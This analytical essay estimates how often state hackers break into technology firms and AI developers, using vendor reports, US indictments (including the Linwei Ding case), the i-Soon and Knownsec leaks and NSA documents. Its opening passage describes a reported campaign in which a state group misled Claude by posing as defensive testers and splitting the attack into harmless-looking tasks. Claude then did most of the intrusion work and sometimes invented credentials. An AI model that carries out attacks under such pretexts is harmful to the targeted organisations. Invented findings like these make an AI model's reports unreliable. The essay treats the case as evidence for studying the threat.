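Outsiders rarely see both the attempts and the successes in a state campaign, because victims tend not to notice attacks that fail. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports both. In September 2025 the company discovered that hackers were using its Claude model to attack roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions". Anthropic's shorter announcement attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

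The hackers chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms running defensive tests. They also built a framework that split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tried the passwords it collected. People approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in and choosing what data to take, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. Because that work went through its service, Anthropic could see the targets that the hackers failed to breach as well as those they breached.

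If "a handful" means four, the attacks succeeded against 13 per cent of targets. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 31 per cent. At least one success went well beyond initial access. Claude searched a technology company's databases and sorted the proprietary information it found by intelligence value. The 13 per cent is close to the 10 per cent for Microsoft's resellers, but two rough ratios from campaigns four years apart provide little basis for an estimate.

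The true success rate may have been higher or lower. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, which may have stopped attacks that would have worked. It could see only what the hackers did with Claude, and they may have entered other targets by different means. But Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery, so some apparent successes were false, and Anthropic had to check them. The report names no victims and contains no technical traces that outsiders could use to verify either number.

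Estimating a yearly rate also requires knowing how many such campaigns a firm faces. At a 13 per cent chance of success, two campaigns a year would produce an average of about 0.27 footholds a year, and one every ten years would produce about 0.013. Anthropic's case does not show which frequency is closer for a typical technology firm.

Campaigns like this may not stay visible for long, because a state that runs a downloaded model on its own computers leaves no record with an AI company. So far, such campaigns seem to account for little state hacking. According to a digest of the 2026 *Digital Defense Report* from Microsoft (2026), the volume of AI-orchestrated activity remains low, and people still meaningfully direct most complex intrusions.

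### Which intrusions vendors write about

Vendors publish only some of what they find. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) argues that commercial interests determine which part. Public reports advertise the private intelligence and protection that vendors sell, so vendors prefer to write about unusual techniques, prominent victims and notorious attackers. Activists and charities can't afford the products, and hackers can often get into their systems with cheap, familiar methods, so attacks on them make poor advertisements.

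To test this, the three researchers collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, of which 629 came from vendors and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the vendors' reports, or 13 per cent, discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. To check whether this was simply because states rarely attack such groups, the researchers also looked at APT28, a Russian military hacking group for which they had some information about targets. Civil society accounted for 21 per cent of the targets in one of its phishing campaigns and 36 per cent in another. Of 57 commercial reports on the group, 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority.

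The APT28 comparison is persuasive evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence of the motive behind it. Vendors may miss attacks on activists because activists don't run their software, not because they see the attacks and choose not to publish them. The independent reports are also biased, towards civil society, as the researchers acknowledge, and Deibert directs Citizen Lab, the best known of the centres that produce them.

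Both explanations imply that rich technology firms take up too large a share of public reporting, because they can afford monitoring and an attack on them makes a good story. But intrusions into them can still be undercounted. Suppose states break into 100 technology firms and 100 charities, and vendors publish 20 of the technology cases and two of the charity cases. Technology firms then make up 91 per cent of the published cases instead of half, yet 80 of the 100 intrusions into them are missing. Maschmeyer similarly warned organisations, in comments to Cybersecurity Dive, that public reports leave out a significant amount of activity that may threaten them. Paying clients can also insist on confidentiality, so a published case may not identify the firm, and a count of named victims will miss it.

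RAND warns that the best hackers are missing from public records. Vendors prefer to report unusual techniques, so they may also leave out detected intrusions in which a spy bought a password and logged in. If both effects are strong, public records will underrepresent both the most skilful intrusions and the most routine, and it isn't obvious which omission is larger.

Vendors' choice of which attackers to report on creates another gap. Most vendors are in North America. China, Russia and Iran accounted for 88 per cent of the threats to civil society that commercial reports attributed to a state. The independent centres also documented operations by Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and other governments that didn't appear in the vendors' reports on civil society. Vendors might also be slow to report a friendly government's intrusion into an American AI developer, even if they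 found it.

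## Indictments and economic espionage prosecutions

US prosecutors may have to prove their allegations to a jury, so their indictments are more specific about who did what to whom than vendor reports, which often describe the malware but leave out the victim. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of two Chinese hackers, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, lists 25 victims by type and location, with the months when the men were active at each and, for most, how many gigabytes they took. The breach databases and investigators' caseloads don't contain comparable detail.

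An indictment is an accusation, approved by grand jurors who hear only from prosecutors and need to find only probable cause. Hackers who stay in China never face a trial where a defence lawyer could challenge the dates or the alleged link to the government. Employees accused of stealing secrets usually do face a court, and prosecutors sometimes fail to prove the link to a government.

### Hacking charges and trade-secret charges

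Prosecutors charge break-ins mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to a computer whoever benefits. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 covers theft of trade secrets by any method, including by employees with valid passwords. Section 1831 of that Act, *economic espionage*, applies when the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body tied to one. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, by the law firm Sidley, describes such a body as any entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. Section 1832, *theft of trade secrets*, requires no link to a foreign state. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each count of economic espionage and ten for each count of trade-secret theft.

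An analyst counting state thefts has to read what the defendants allegedly did, because counting only section 1831 cases would miss some state thefts and include some thefts that no government asked for. Prosecutors charged Li and Dong under section 1832, although the indictment describes an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) supplying Li with malware. They didn't use the Economic Espionage Act at all in their charges against the hacking group APT10. Conversely, an engineer can violate section 1831 by stealing a design on his own initiative to sell to a state-owned company.

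### The main hacking indictments

The U.S. Department of Justice announced the first US charges against state hackers for spying on companies in May 2014, against five officers in Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (*U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*). Most of the later cases involve China's Ministry of State Security, including those against APT10 (*Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*) and APT40 (*Indictment*, 2021). The department has also charged members of APT31 (*Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*), as well as members of APT27 and employees of the contractor i-Soon (*Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*).

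| Case and date made public | Technology victims | Period of activity | Stage reached | Delay from first intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 61398, May 2014 | Five companies in nuclear power, metals and solar (plus a trade union) | 2008 to early 2013 for the dated acts | Emails or files taken from three companies; passwords or computer details from two | About 6 years |
| APT10, December 2018 | More than 45 technology companies and US agencies, plus clients of IT providers | 2006 to 2018 | Data taken from at least 15 technology companies; access to more than 25 others | About 12 years |
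| Li and Dong, July 2020 | 24 listed firms, eight of them in software or games | December 2014 to April 2020 for listed victims | Data taken from 20 of the 24 | 5½ years from the first listed victim; almost 11 from the start of the alleged conspiracy |
| APT40, July 2021 | Eight companies identified by letter, in IT, defence, aviation, chemicals and other industries | 2011 to 2018 | Trade secrets taken from some; malware or hijacked email accounts at others | About 10 years |
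| APT31, March 2024 | US businesses, alongside politicians and critics of China | About 2010 to 2024 | Confirmed and possible thefts, with no breakdown | About 14 years |
| APT27, March 2025 | Technology companies and defence contractors, among others | From 2013 | Data stolen for sale | About 12 years |

The APT10 announcement is unusual in separating firms that lost data from firms where the hackers only gained access. At least 15 of roughly 40 technology companies lost data. In Li and Dong's case, 20 of 24 victims did. The difference probably has more to do with how prosecutors chose their examples than with the hackers' skill, since the American part of the Li and Dong list includes only victims that lost data. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often hackers who gain access go on to steal data.

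The dates in indictments show how quickly a theft can happen. According to the APT40 indictment, hackers sent a deceptive email to a Californian defence contractor on 4 August 2016 and by 28 September had copied hundreds of its documents into a folder, ready to steal. At a contractor in Virginia, they allegedly installed malware on 25 October 2017 and took submarine and missile research 26 days later, on 20 November. The median time to discover an intrusion in Mandiant's espionage cases was 122 days, which would have been too late to stop either theft.

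The delays in the table run from a campaign's first intrusion, so they overstate the wait for a typical victim. For the 25 victims in the Li and Dong indictment, the median gap between first activity and publication was 28 months. But the longer delays explain why indictments say so little about leading AI developers, whose models became an obvious prize only in the past few years. If a state broke into one in 2024 and prosecutors took between six and 14 years, the indictment would appear between 2030 and 2038. The current absence of such a case is therefore weak evidence that no break-in has happened. (The last victim on Li and Dong's list, from April 2020, is a British firm working on AI and cancer research.)

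### A minimum from one indictment

Li and Dong's indictment is the best of these for calculating a yearly number, because it dates every listed victim. Of the 25 victims, 24 are firms and one is the Hanford Site, a US Department of Energy nuclear site. The hackers were first active at one firm in 2014, three in 2015, one in 2016, five in 2017, four in 2018, seven in 2019 and three in early 2020. That makes 20 firms in the five full years from 2015 to 2019, or an average of four a year.

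Some of those 20 may not belong in a count of state intrusions. The indictment says the men stole partly for their own profit but doesn't identify which thefts those were. They plausibly include the thefts from the three games companies and from a Massachusetts software firm, from which Li demanded $15,000 in cryptocurrency. The hackers also took two drug companies' data from a research and testing firm that isn't on the list, rather than from the companies themselves. Removing the four doubtful firms and counting the testing firm instead of the two drug companies leaves 15, or three a year.

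Even the lower figure is close to a minimum for these two men. According to the indictment, the conspirators compromised hundreds of victims, and those listed are only a small percentage. If "hundreds" means at least 200 over almost 11 years, the average was at least 18 a year, although that total includes governments, campaign groups and individual dissidents. The list also omits any victims the investigators never found, and it covers only two of the hackers working for the MSS.

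Converting this minimum into a rate would require the number of firms at risk, which isn't in the indictment. If 10,000 firms worldwide held technology that Li and Dong might have wanted, three victims a year would mean 0.0003 intrusions per firm per year. With a hundred equally active pairs of hackers, the rate would be 0.03. The numbers of firms and pairs are invented, but they show how the total risk to a firm can be substantial even when each team has few victims.

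The indictment also suggests that intrusions are not independent. The hackers returned, or tried to return, to at least five of the 25 victims, sometimes years later. In March 2020 they had new access to the email server of a gas-turbine engineering company, almost two years after first stealing from the company. The new attempts failed at Hanford and two other victims, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* attributes several such failures to the FBI and network defenders. A firm that has already lost data to a state should probably assume a higher intrusion rate than its industry's average.

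Li and Dong typically stole whatever each victim was best known for, such as source code from software companies and weapon designs from defence contractors. For an AI developer, the equivalent would presumably be model weights or training code.

### Insiders and the Linwei Ding case

Trade-secret cases are mostly evidence about theft by employees. Chenguang Gong, an engineer, pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft after transferring more than 3,600 files from a company near Los Angeles, and received 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The technology involved was for detecting missile launches and helping fighter aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles. Hao Zhang was convicted at trial of economic espionage as well as trade-secret theft but received only 18 months, according to the department's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft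 Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy*. The name of the offence is evidently a poor guide to how seriously a court treats the theft.

The most important case for AI developers is Linwei Ding's. Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied information from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. During that time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told investors he could adapt Google's designs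 to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

The stolen secrets described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. They could help someone build the machines used to train AI models, but they did not include model weights.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of all 14. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

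The ruling depended on what Ding intended at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors had told the jury that he committed them between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with bodies tied to the Chinese government, such as his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, came from the following autumn. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

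Prosecutors argued, reasonably, that Ding could have conceived the plan to partner with state bodies as early as May 2022, and the jury evidently accepted enough of this to convict. But the judge thought no reasonable jury could infer the earlier intent from the later conduct.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He also ordered two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and four entities linked to a Chinese start-up investor (VOA Chinese, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*). The sanctions law covers significant theft of trade secrets and does not require proof that a government directed it.

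A count of state thefts based on convictions would have included Ding from January 2026 until August. He does not belong in a count of state intrusions, because he was an employee using his own access and nobody showed that a government directed him. His case is still important evidence about AI developers' exposure. The judge called his thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet he copied files for almost a year and still had them eight months later. A state that recruited someone in a similar position could help them avoid detection.

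Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer, cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation by inviting him to give a talk in China. Belgian police arrested Xu when he travelled to meet the engineer in 2018, and a US jury convicted him in 2021. His case is much better evidence of state direction than Ding's, although it also involved an insider.

### Did prosecutors inflate China's share?

The Justice Department has said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60 per cent of its trade-secret cases have some connection to China. Critics think those shares partly reflect where prosecutors looked. The department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, made Chinese economic espionage a priority.

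The Justice Department never published a clear definition of a China Initiative case, so Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* built their own database. By December 2021 they had found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding links to China from universities or funding agencies.

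Several of the academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, after finding no evidence that he had schemed to defraud NASA. His lawyer told Times Higher Education that a directive to find Chinese espionage had driven the FBI to invent a crime (*China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*). Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022. However, the conviction share is low partly because some cases are pending and some defendants are hackers in China whom no US court could try, so it does not mean that three-quarters of the accusations were false.

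*Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), by the legal scholar Andrew Kim, examines a sample of 136 Economic Espionage Act cases with 187 defendants. People of Chinese heritage made up 17 per cent of defendants up to 2008 and 52 per cent from 2009 to 2015. About 21 per cent of the Chinese defendants were never proved guilty of espionage or another serious crime, compared with 11 per cent of defendants with Western names. This difference is consistent with prosecutors charging Chinese suspects on weaker evidence, but cases that depend on witnesses and documents abroad may also be harder to prove.

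Weak cases alone can't account for the high Chinese share. Removing 21 per cent of the Chinese defendants and 11 per cent of everyone else would lower the Chinese share after 2008 only from 52 to about 49 per cent. The increase also began almost a decade before the China Initiative. But investigators who search harder for thieves from one group will also find more guilty ones, and that bias won't show up in conviction rates. A defendant's heritage is also a poor measure of who benefits from a theft.

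In April 2025, the judge in Ding's case, Chhabria, said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In the department's defense, the evidence of Chinese government involvement in the hacking indictments is much more specific than an ethnic background or a job offer. Enforcement priorities probably inflated China's share of prosecutions, but there is no good way to tell by how much. They have less effect on a minimum count of thefts, as long as the individual cases are sound.

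### How thefts become public cases

Prosecutors need a person to charge, and careful hackers are harder to identify. In the APT40 case, one defendant used the alias "goodperson", which was also the password for malware on several victims' networks. Li and Dong mostly exploited publicly known software flaws and often used a hacking tool that anyone could download. When Li struggled to break into a Burmese human rights group's mail server, the MSS officer gave him a previously unknown flaw, so better methods were available. Indictments probably underrepresent operations that used such methods from the start.

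Prosecutors also need victims to cooperate. The hackers stole designs from Westinghouse while it was building four power plants in China and negotiating with a state-owned enterprise there. A company in that position has a commercial reason to avoid a public accusation, and a trial might expose more of the technology it wants to protect. AI developers that don't sell their models in China have less business to lose, but they may be just as reluctant to describe their security in court.

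Some of the best evidence never reaches a grand jury because it is secret. If a US intelligence agency learns of a theft by spying on the thieves, an indictment could reveal how it found out. Prosecutors can look for other evidence, such as records from victims and email providers, but if there is none, the government may prefer to keep watching the thieves rather than charge them. Thefts from AI developers could be especially likely to go uncharged for this reason if the developers' security is a high priority for the intelligence agencies.

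Politics affects the timing of indictments. The University of Southern California's *Exchange Database* records that Chinese military hackers had penetrated hundreds of US entities since 2002, while the 2014 case focused on five companies. The Obama administration had decided the year before to confront China publicly. In the APT40 case, the indictment stayed sealed from 28 May 2021 until mid-July, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* accompanied an international condemnation of Chinese hacking. A cluster of indictments in one year may therefore reflect diplomacy, so analysts looking for changes in state activity should sort cases by intrusion date.

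## Leaked intelligence and contractor documents

Breach databases, investigators' caseloads and indictments mostly depend on a defender noticing the intruder. Hackers also keep records, such as lists of networks they can enter, stolen files set aside as samples for customers, and chats about fees. When these records leak, they can reveal intrusions that the victims never discovered or never disclosed. A count based on them depends on whether the hackers recorded each intrusion, whether that record leaked, and whether it was true.

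### i-Soon's list of operations

On 16 February 2024 an anonymous user of the code-sharing site GitHub posted internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacks for Chinese government agencies. *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a series of reports by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, is one of the most detailed accounts of the files. The leak contained more than 570 files, images and chat messages, including contract books, staff lists, logs from hacked phone companies and a table of hacking operations in progress.

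The table's ten columns cover the target's name, country and type, the kind of data, the size and date of a sample, and i-Soon's access. BfV analysed 78 entries in 24 countries and territories, concentrated in Hong Kong, Thailand, Taiwan, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Mongolia. Government bodies made up 34 entries (about 44 per cent) and telecoms companies 19 (about 24 per cent). The other 25 were in medicine, education, or science and technology, with no more than 11 in any one of these sectors. Science and technology therefore accounted for at most 14 per cent of entries, and some of those may be research institutes rather than firms.

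The entries cover up to two years in which BfV believes i-Soon had access to the networks, though individual intrusions did not necessarily last that long. BfV concludes that the compromises were long and often gave i-Soon administrator privileges. i-Soon offered full control of a Kazakh telecoms company's internal network and live searches of its customers' call records.

i-Soon sent customers a sample before they bought. If they approved, it delivered the full dataset, and if they refused, it went to get something else. The sample from the Kazakh company alone was 820 gigabytes. This practice makes the table more believable than i-Soon's brochures, because a customer who has seen 820 gigabytes of a company's files has good evidence that someone broke in.

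The brochures deserve less trust. i-Soon advertised a stock of previously unknown software flaws, but *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon’s commercial offering*, by the French security company HarfangLab, found no sign that i-Soon could develop attacks on such flaws itself. HarfangLab thinks i-Soon mostly relied on deceptive emails and repackaged free tools. It also compiled a list of i-Soon's targets from all the leaked documents, but warned that i-Soon may have invented some victims to impress customers, that many real victims are probably missing, and that for some organisations the files don't show whether i-Soon broke in or only considered it.

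The files seem genuine. *Unmasking I-Soon*, which the US security company SentinelOne published soon after the leak, treated their authenticity as undecided. HarfangLab later reported that nobody in the field was disputing it, because internet addresses in the files matched known hacking campaigns. But HarfangLab couldn't rule out that the leaker had removed or altered some documents.

### From one contractor to the rest

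BfV argues from the leak that if one medium-sized company did all this, many others must be doing similar work. It concludes that it is "extremely likely" that a large number of successful attacks worldwide remain undetected.

The first half of this argument is well supported. In i-Soon's files, HarfangLab found a note beside the British foreign ministry saying that another contractor had already taken it. i-Soon also did business with Chengdu 404, whose staff US prosecutors charged with hacking in 2020. The two companies had agreed not to poach each other's employees. The first report in BfV's series describes an established industry with intense competition, low wages and layers of subcontractors.

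The total depends heavily on the number of contractors, and nobody has published a good count. If i-Soon's 78 operations all began within two years, it started about 39 a year. At that pace, a hypothetical fifty contractors would start 1,950 operations a year, including up to 275 in science and technology if their targets resembled i-Soon's. A hypothetical five would start 195, including up to 27 in science and technology. Multiplying also assumes that contractors don't hit the same organisations, but the note about the foreign ministry suggests that they sometimes want the same ones.

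The second half of BfV's argument, that many attacks are undetected, doesn't follow from the volume of hacking. It depends on how many of i-Soon's victims had noticed, and BfV gives no figure for that. Security companies had certainly noticed some of the activity. ESET had been tracking a group it called Fishmonger, and Trend Micro one it called Earth Lusca, and both companies linked those groups to i-Soon after the leak. Other vendors told HarfangLab that traces in the files matched campaigns that nobody had discussed publicly. Those campaigns were detected but not disclosed, so they are evidence of a different gap from the one BfV describes. (Researchers can match leaked victim lists against public reports to estimate the size of the hidden share, a method with assumptions of its own.)

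BfV is probably still right about the direction. i-Soon's methods were crude, and HarfangLab thinks the company's main difficulty was processing the stolen data rather than breaking into networks. More careful hackers should be harder to notice. But many of the networks on i-Soon's list belonged to Asian ministries and phone companies, and its success against them is weak evidence of how it would do against a well-defended American technology firm.

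### Victims in the 2025 indictment

In March 2025 US prosecutors unsealed charges against eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of the police and the Ministry of State Security between about 2016 and 2023, and billed them between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked. All ten defendants were still at large when the charges became public.

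The indictment also shows that the leak was incomplete. Tucker and Kang (2025) point out in *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors* that the leaked files contained little about the United States, whereas the indictment describes a series of American victims. HarfangLab's list from the leak has one US entry, a foreign-policy institute. The indictment adds newspapers, a state university, the New York State Assembly, a large religious organisation and several federal agencies.

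The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* lists 15 victims, including three that the hackers are not alleged to have breached. i-Soon sent deceptive emails to more than 100 accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, but the attack failed. An attack on the Commerce Department and its trade agency also failed, partly because the trade agency required a second proof of identity at login. The indictment alleges only attempts against a human rights group in Texas. The hackers allegedly entered the accounts or systems of the other 12 organisations or individuals, so counting all 15 as successful intrusions would overstate the number by a quarter.

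Even a complete list of i-Soon's own operations would omit some of the 12. An associate of the company, not i-Soon itself, obtained access to three of the four foreign ministries. Police officers used a tool that i-Soon had sold them against one New York newspaper, and a contractor's records won't necessarily include what its customers do with its software.

Prices are another clue to how much is missing. i-Soon had revenue of tens of millions of dollars in 2021. Assuming for illustration that only $2 million of that came from hacked inboxes, the company sold between 27 and 200 inboxes that year. This range can't be converted into a number of victims, because one organisation can have many inboxes. i-Soon got access to about 200 email addresses at the religious organisation alone.

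### Contractors who choose their own targets

i-Soon often broke into networks on its own initiative and then looked for a bureau that would buy the contents, whereas most discussions of state hacking assume that a government picks the target first. BfV found a chat in which i-Soon offered data about NATO's secretary general and the clients declined. According to SentinelOne, an employee also hacked a university that wasn't on the target list, and a supervisor dismissed it as an accident.

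These break-ins only partly fit the definition of a state intrusion. i-Soon did its speculative hacking without specific orders, but it made its living from government customers and sold them the results. It seems reasonable to count such cases, at least when a state agency buys the data, because counting only commissioned break-ins would miss a real part of a firm's risk.

HarfangLab found hints that i-Soon kept dormant access to some networks in case a customer turned up later. A firm whose network is compromised this way has lost nothing yet, and its files show no sign of theft. But if its technology suddenly becomes valuable, the intruders can steal it at once, without the new break-in that defenders might be watching for.

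Technology companies feature more prominently in a separate indictment from the same week, against the hackers Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai. The U.S. Department of Justice describes seven American victims, identified by letter. Three were technology companies or organisations: a defence technology company, a communications provider, and an engineering and research organisation. The others were a law firm, a county government, a university health system and a think tank. Yin allegedly broke in and Zhou sold the data or the access. Some of the stolen data went to i-Soon, according to *DoJ Busts Alleged Global Hacking-for-Hire Network* (Jackson, 2025), so the same theft could appear in two contractors' records.

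The motive could be money. Schneier (2025), in *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted*, quotes a news report that Yin told a colleague he wanted to "break into a big target" and hoped to earn enough to buy a car. A hacker paid this way earns nothing from failed attempts, so he has a reason to prefer easy networks unless a harder one would sell for much more.

i-Soon probably hacked so few technology companies largely because of who its customers were. The government customers on its website were essentially police departments, which want to find dissidents, follow phone calls and stop illegal gambling. Data from airlines and phone companies is more useful for that work than chip designs, which don't help with it. By contrast, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, the hackers whom prosecutors linked to the MSS, allegedly stole mostly from firms. i-Soon's list is therefore weak evidence that Chinese state hackers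 leave technology companies alone.

SentinelOne also argues that a contractor's past targets are a poor guide to its future ones. i-Soon competed for small contracts from many agencies, and it earned $55,000 for collecting data from a Vietnamese ministry. A new customer could give the same team a completely different target the following month. This argument is persuasive for any single contractor but less so for the industry as a whole, because BfV found that i-Soon's targets coincided with China's geopolitical interests, which don't change from month to month. On either view, the absence of AI companies from a list compiled before 2024 should give an AI developer little reassurance.

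### The disputed Knownsec files

In early November 2025, someone uploaded more than 12,000 internal documents from Knownsec, a Beijing security company that also works for China's police and military. Knownsec runs ZoomEye, a search engine that scans the internet for connected devices and records what software they use.

News coverage concentrated on a spreadsheet of 80 foreign organisations, which TechRadar's *Data breach at mysterious Chinese firm reveals state-owned cyber weapons* describes as targets that Knownsec reportedly attacked. The associated data included 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration records, 3 terabytes of call logs from the South Korean phone company LG U Plus, and 459 gigabytes of transport data from Taiwan. Risky Bulletin's *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked* gives a much milder interpretation, based partly on an analyst called NetAskari, in which Knownsec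 was mostly mapping other countries' networks and collecting data from servers that were already leaking. Copying files from a server that its owner left open is still unauthorised access, but it reveals little about the chance of breaking into a defended network.

A more basic problem is that the 80 organisations may not be Knownsec's. In February 2024 The Washington Post reported that *i-Soon's* files contained a spreadsheet of 80 overseas targets and the same three datasets, in the same sizes. TechRadar also attributes to Knownsec a power bank that secretly steals data, a device SentinelOne had already found in i-Soon's documents. Contractors do trade stolen data, so both companies might have held copies, but it seems more likely that early accounts of the Knownsec leak confused the two.

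Resecurity's *Knownsec Data Breach* is one piece of evidence to the contrary. It repeats the three volumes, and Resecurity, a US security company, claims to have acquired the complete set of files. Unless someone publishes the spreadsheet, it is safest to leave those 80 organisations out of any count. Adding them to the 78 entries from i-Soon could count the same operations twice.

The Knownsec files contain a much larger list whose origin is less doubtful. Resecurity found a database of 24,241 organisations, with nearly 379 million internet addresses and about 3.5 million domain names. KELA's *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak* also describes the tracking of more than 24,000 organisations. The database sorts the organisations by country and sector, and the priority sectors include defence, government, energy, telecoms and finance.

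DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* (2026) calls this database "a foreign-target prioritization engine" and describes Knownsec as an offensive intelligence contractor. DomainTools, which investigates internet infrastructure, worked from only 65 images of documents, many of them about products. The product documents are good evidence of what Knownsec wanted to sell, but not of how often anyone used it. Resecurity quotes one document that goes beyond mapping. Its writer describes a newly public flaw in a company's remote-access equipment, notes that ZoomEye has found about 100,000 of the devices online, and is unsure which ones to target. A map like Knownsec's can evidently help hackers choose victims quickly once a flaw becomes known.

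Even so, being in the database is at most the earliest stage of an intrusion, and for many organisations it may not be part of one at all. ZoomEye scans the whole internet, so an AI developer's addresses could appear in such a database without the developer having attracted any particular interest.

Knownsec also stored large collections of passwords and personal data. Resecurity noticed that some of the companies whose data it held, such as the French cryptocurrency-wallet maker Ledger, had been breached before, and concluded that Knownsec was probably gathering data that others had stolen. Some datasets were labelled "Unknown", which may mean that Knownsec had bought them. Holding a company's data therefore doesn't prove that Knownsec broke into that company.

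### Who gets leaked

Hackers with poor security and unhappy staff are probably the most likely to have their files leaked. i-Soon's employees complained about low pay, and a popular theory is that one of them leaked the documents. HarfangLab's analyst thought it more likely that foreign hackers had broken in. Either way, an elite intelligence unit would probably have protected its files better. Leaks may reveal intrusions that victims didn't notice, but like public breach reports, they underrepresent the most capable attackers.

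The Chinese government has also tried to prevent another leak. According to BfV, one of its first responses was to classify data about government contracts as a state secret. If that deters employees from leaking, fewer contractor records will become public even if the amount of hacking stays the same.

Leaked files from other countries' hackers have so far added little about technology companies. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) examines files from an operator linked to North Korea who was stealing passwords for South Korean and Taiwanese networks. Files from the Iranian group APT35 include payment spreadsheets and an internal ticketing system, according to DomainTools' *Rainy Day Newsletter #12 (but not 35)*. Such records are more useful for estimating an operation's cost and staffing than for calculating a base rate.

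### What the NSA saw

A rival intelligence service can also watch hackers at work. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and that *Der Spiegel* published in January 2015, describe how NSA staff traced Chinese hackers to their own machines and read what the hackers had collected. One slide attributed 30,000 incidents at the US Defense Department to a Chinese campaign, of which more than 500 were significant intrusions. Even an intelligence agency's count can therefore differ about sixtyfold depending on whether it includes all incidents or only significant intrusions.

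The NSA document most relevant to companies came from a different leak. In July 2015 NBC News published a map, from a February 2014 NSA briefing, that marked more than 600 American victims of Chinese espionage over five years, including companies and government bodies. The 2014 indictment of five Chinese military officers named six victims from roughly the same period. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the indictment covered one military unit and the map covered Chinese hackers in general. But anyone who relied on criminal charges at the time would have counted about 1 per cent as many victims as the NSA did.

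Six hundred victims in five years is 120 a year. If half of them were technology firms and 5,000 American firms held technology worth stealing, the rate would be 60 ÷ 5,000, or 0.012 per firm-year. Both assumptions are invented. Even if they were correct, the rate would be too low, because it counts each victim once however often hackers returned and omits intrusions the NSA missed. The map is also more than a decade old.

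## Telling state intrusions from criminal ones

To count a break-in as a state intrusion, investigators first have to work out who was behind it, a process called *attribution*. Indictments and leaked files sometimes name the hackers, but breach databases and vendors' caseloads mostly depend on an investigator's judgement. Investigators can blame a state for a criminal's break-in, record a state's break-in as ordinary crime, or leave a state's break-in unexplained.

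### How investigators work out who did it

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a process with three layers. Technical staff establish how the hackers got in and what they did. Operational analysts combine these findings with non-technical information and compare explanations of what sort of attacker had the skill, preparation and interest. At the strategic level, senior people decide who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one layer to the next, because investigators may be able to establish from a server's logs how someone broke in, but they can rarely determine the motive from them.

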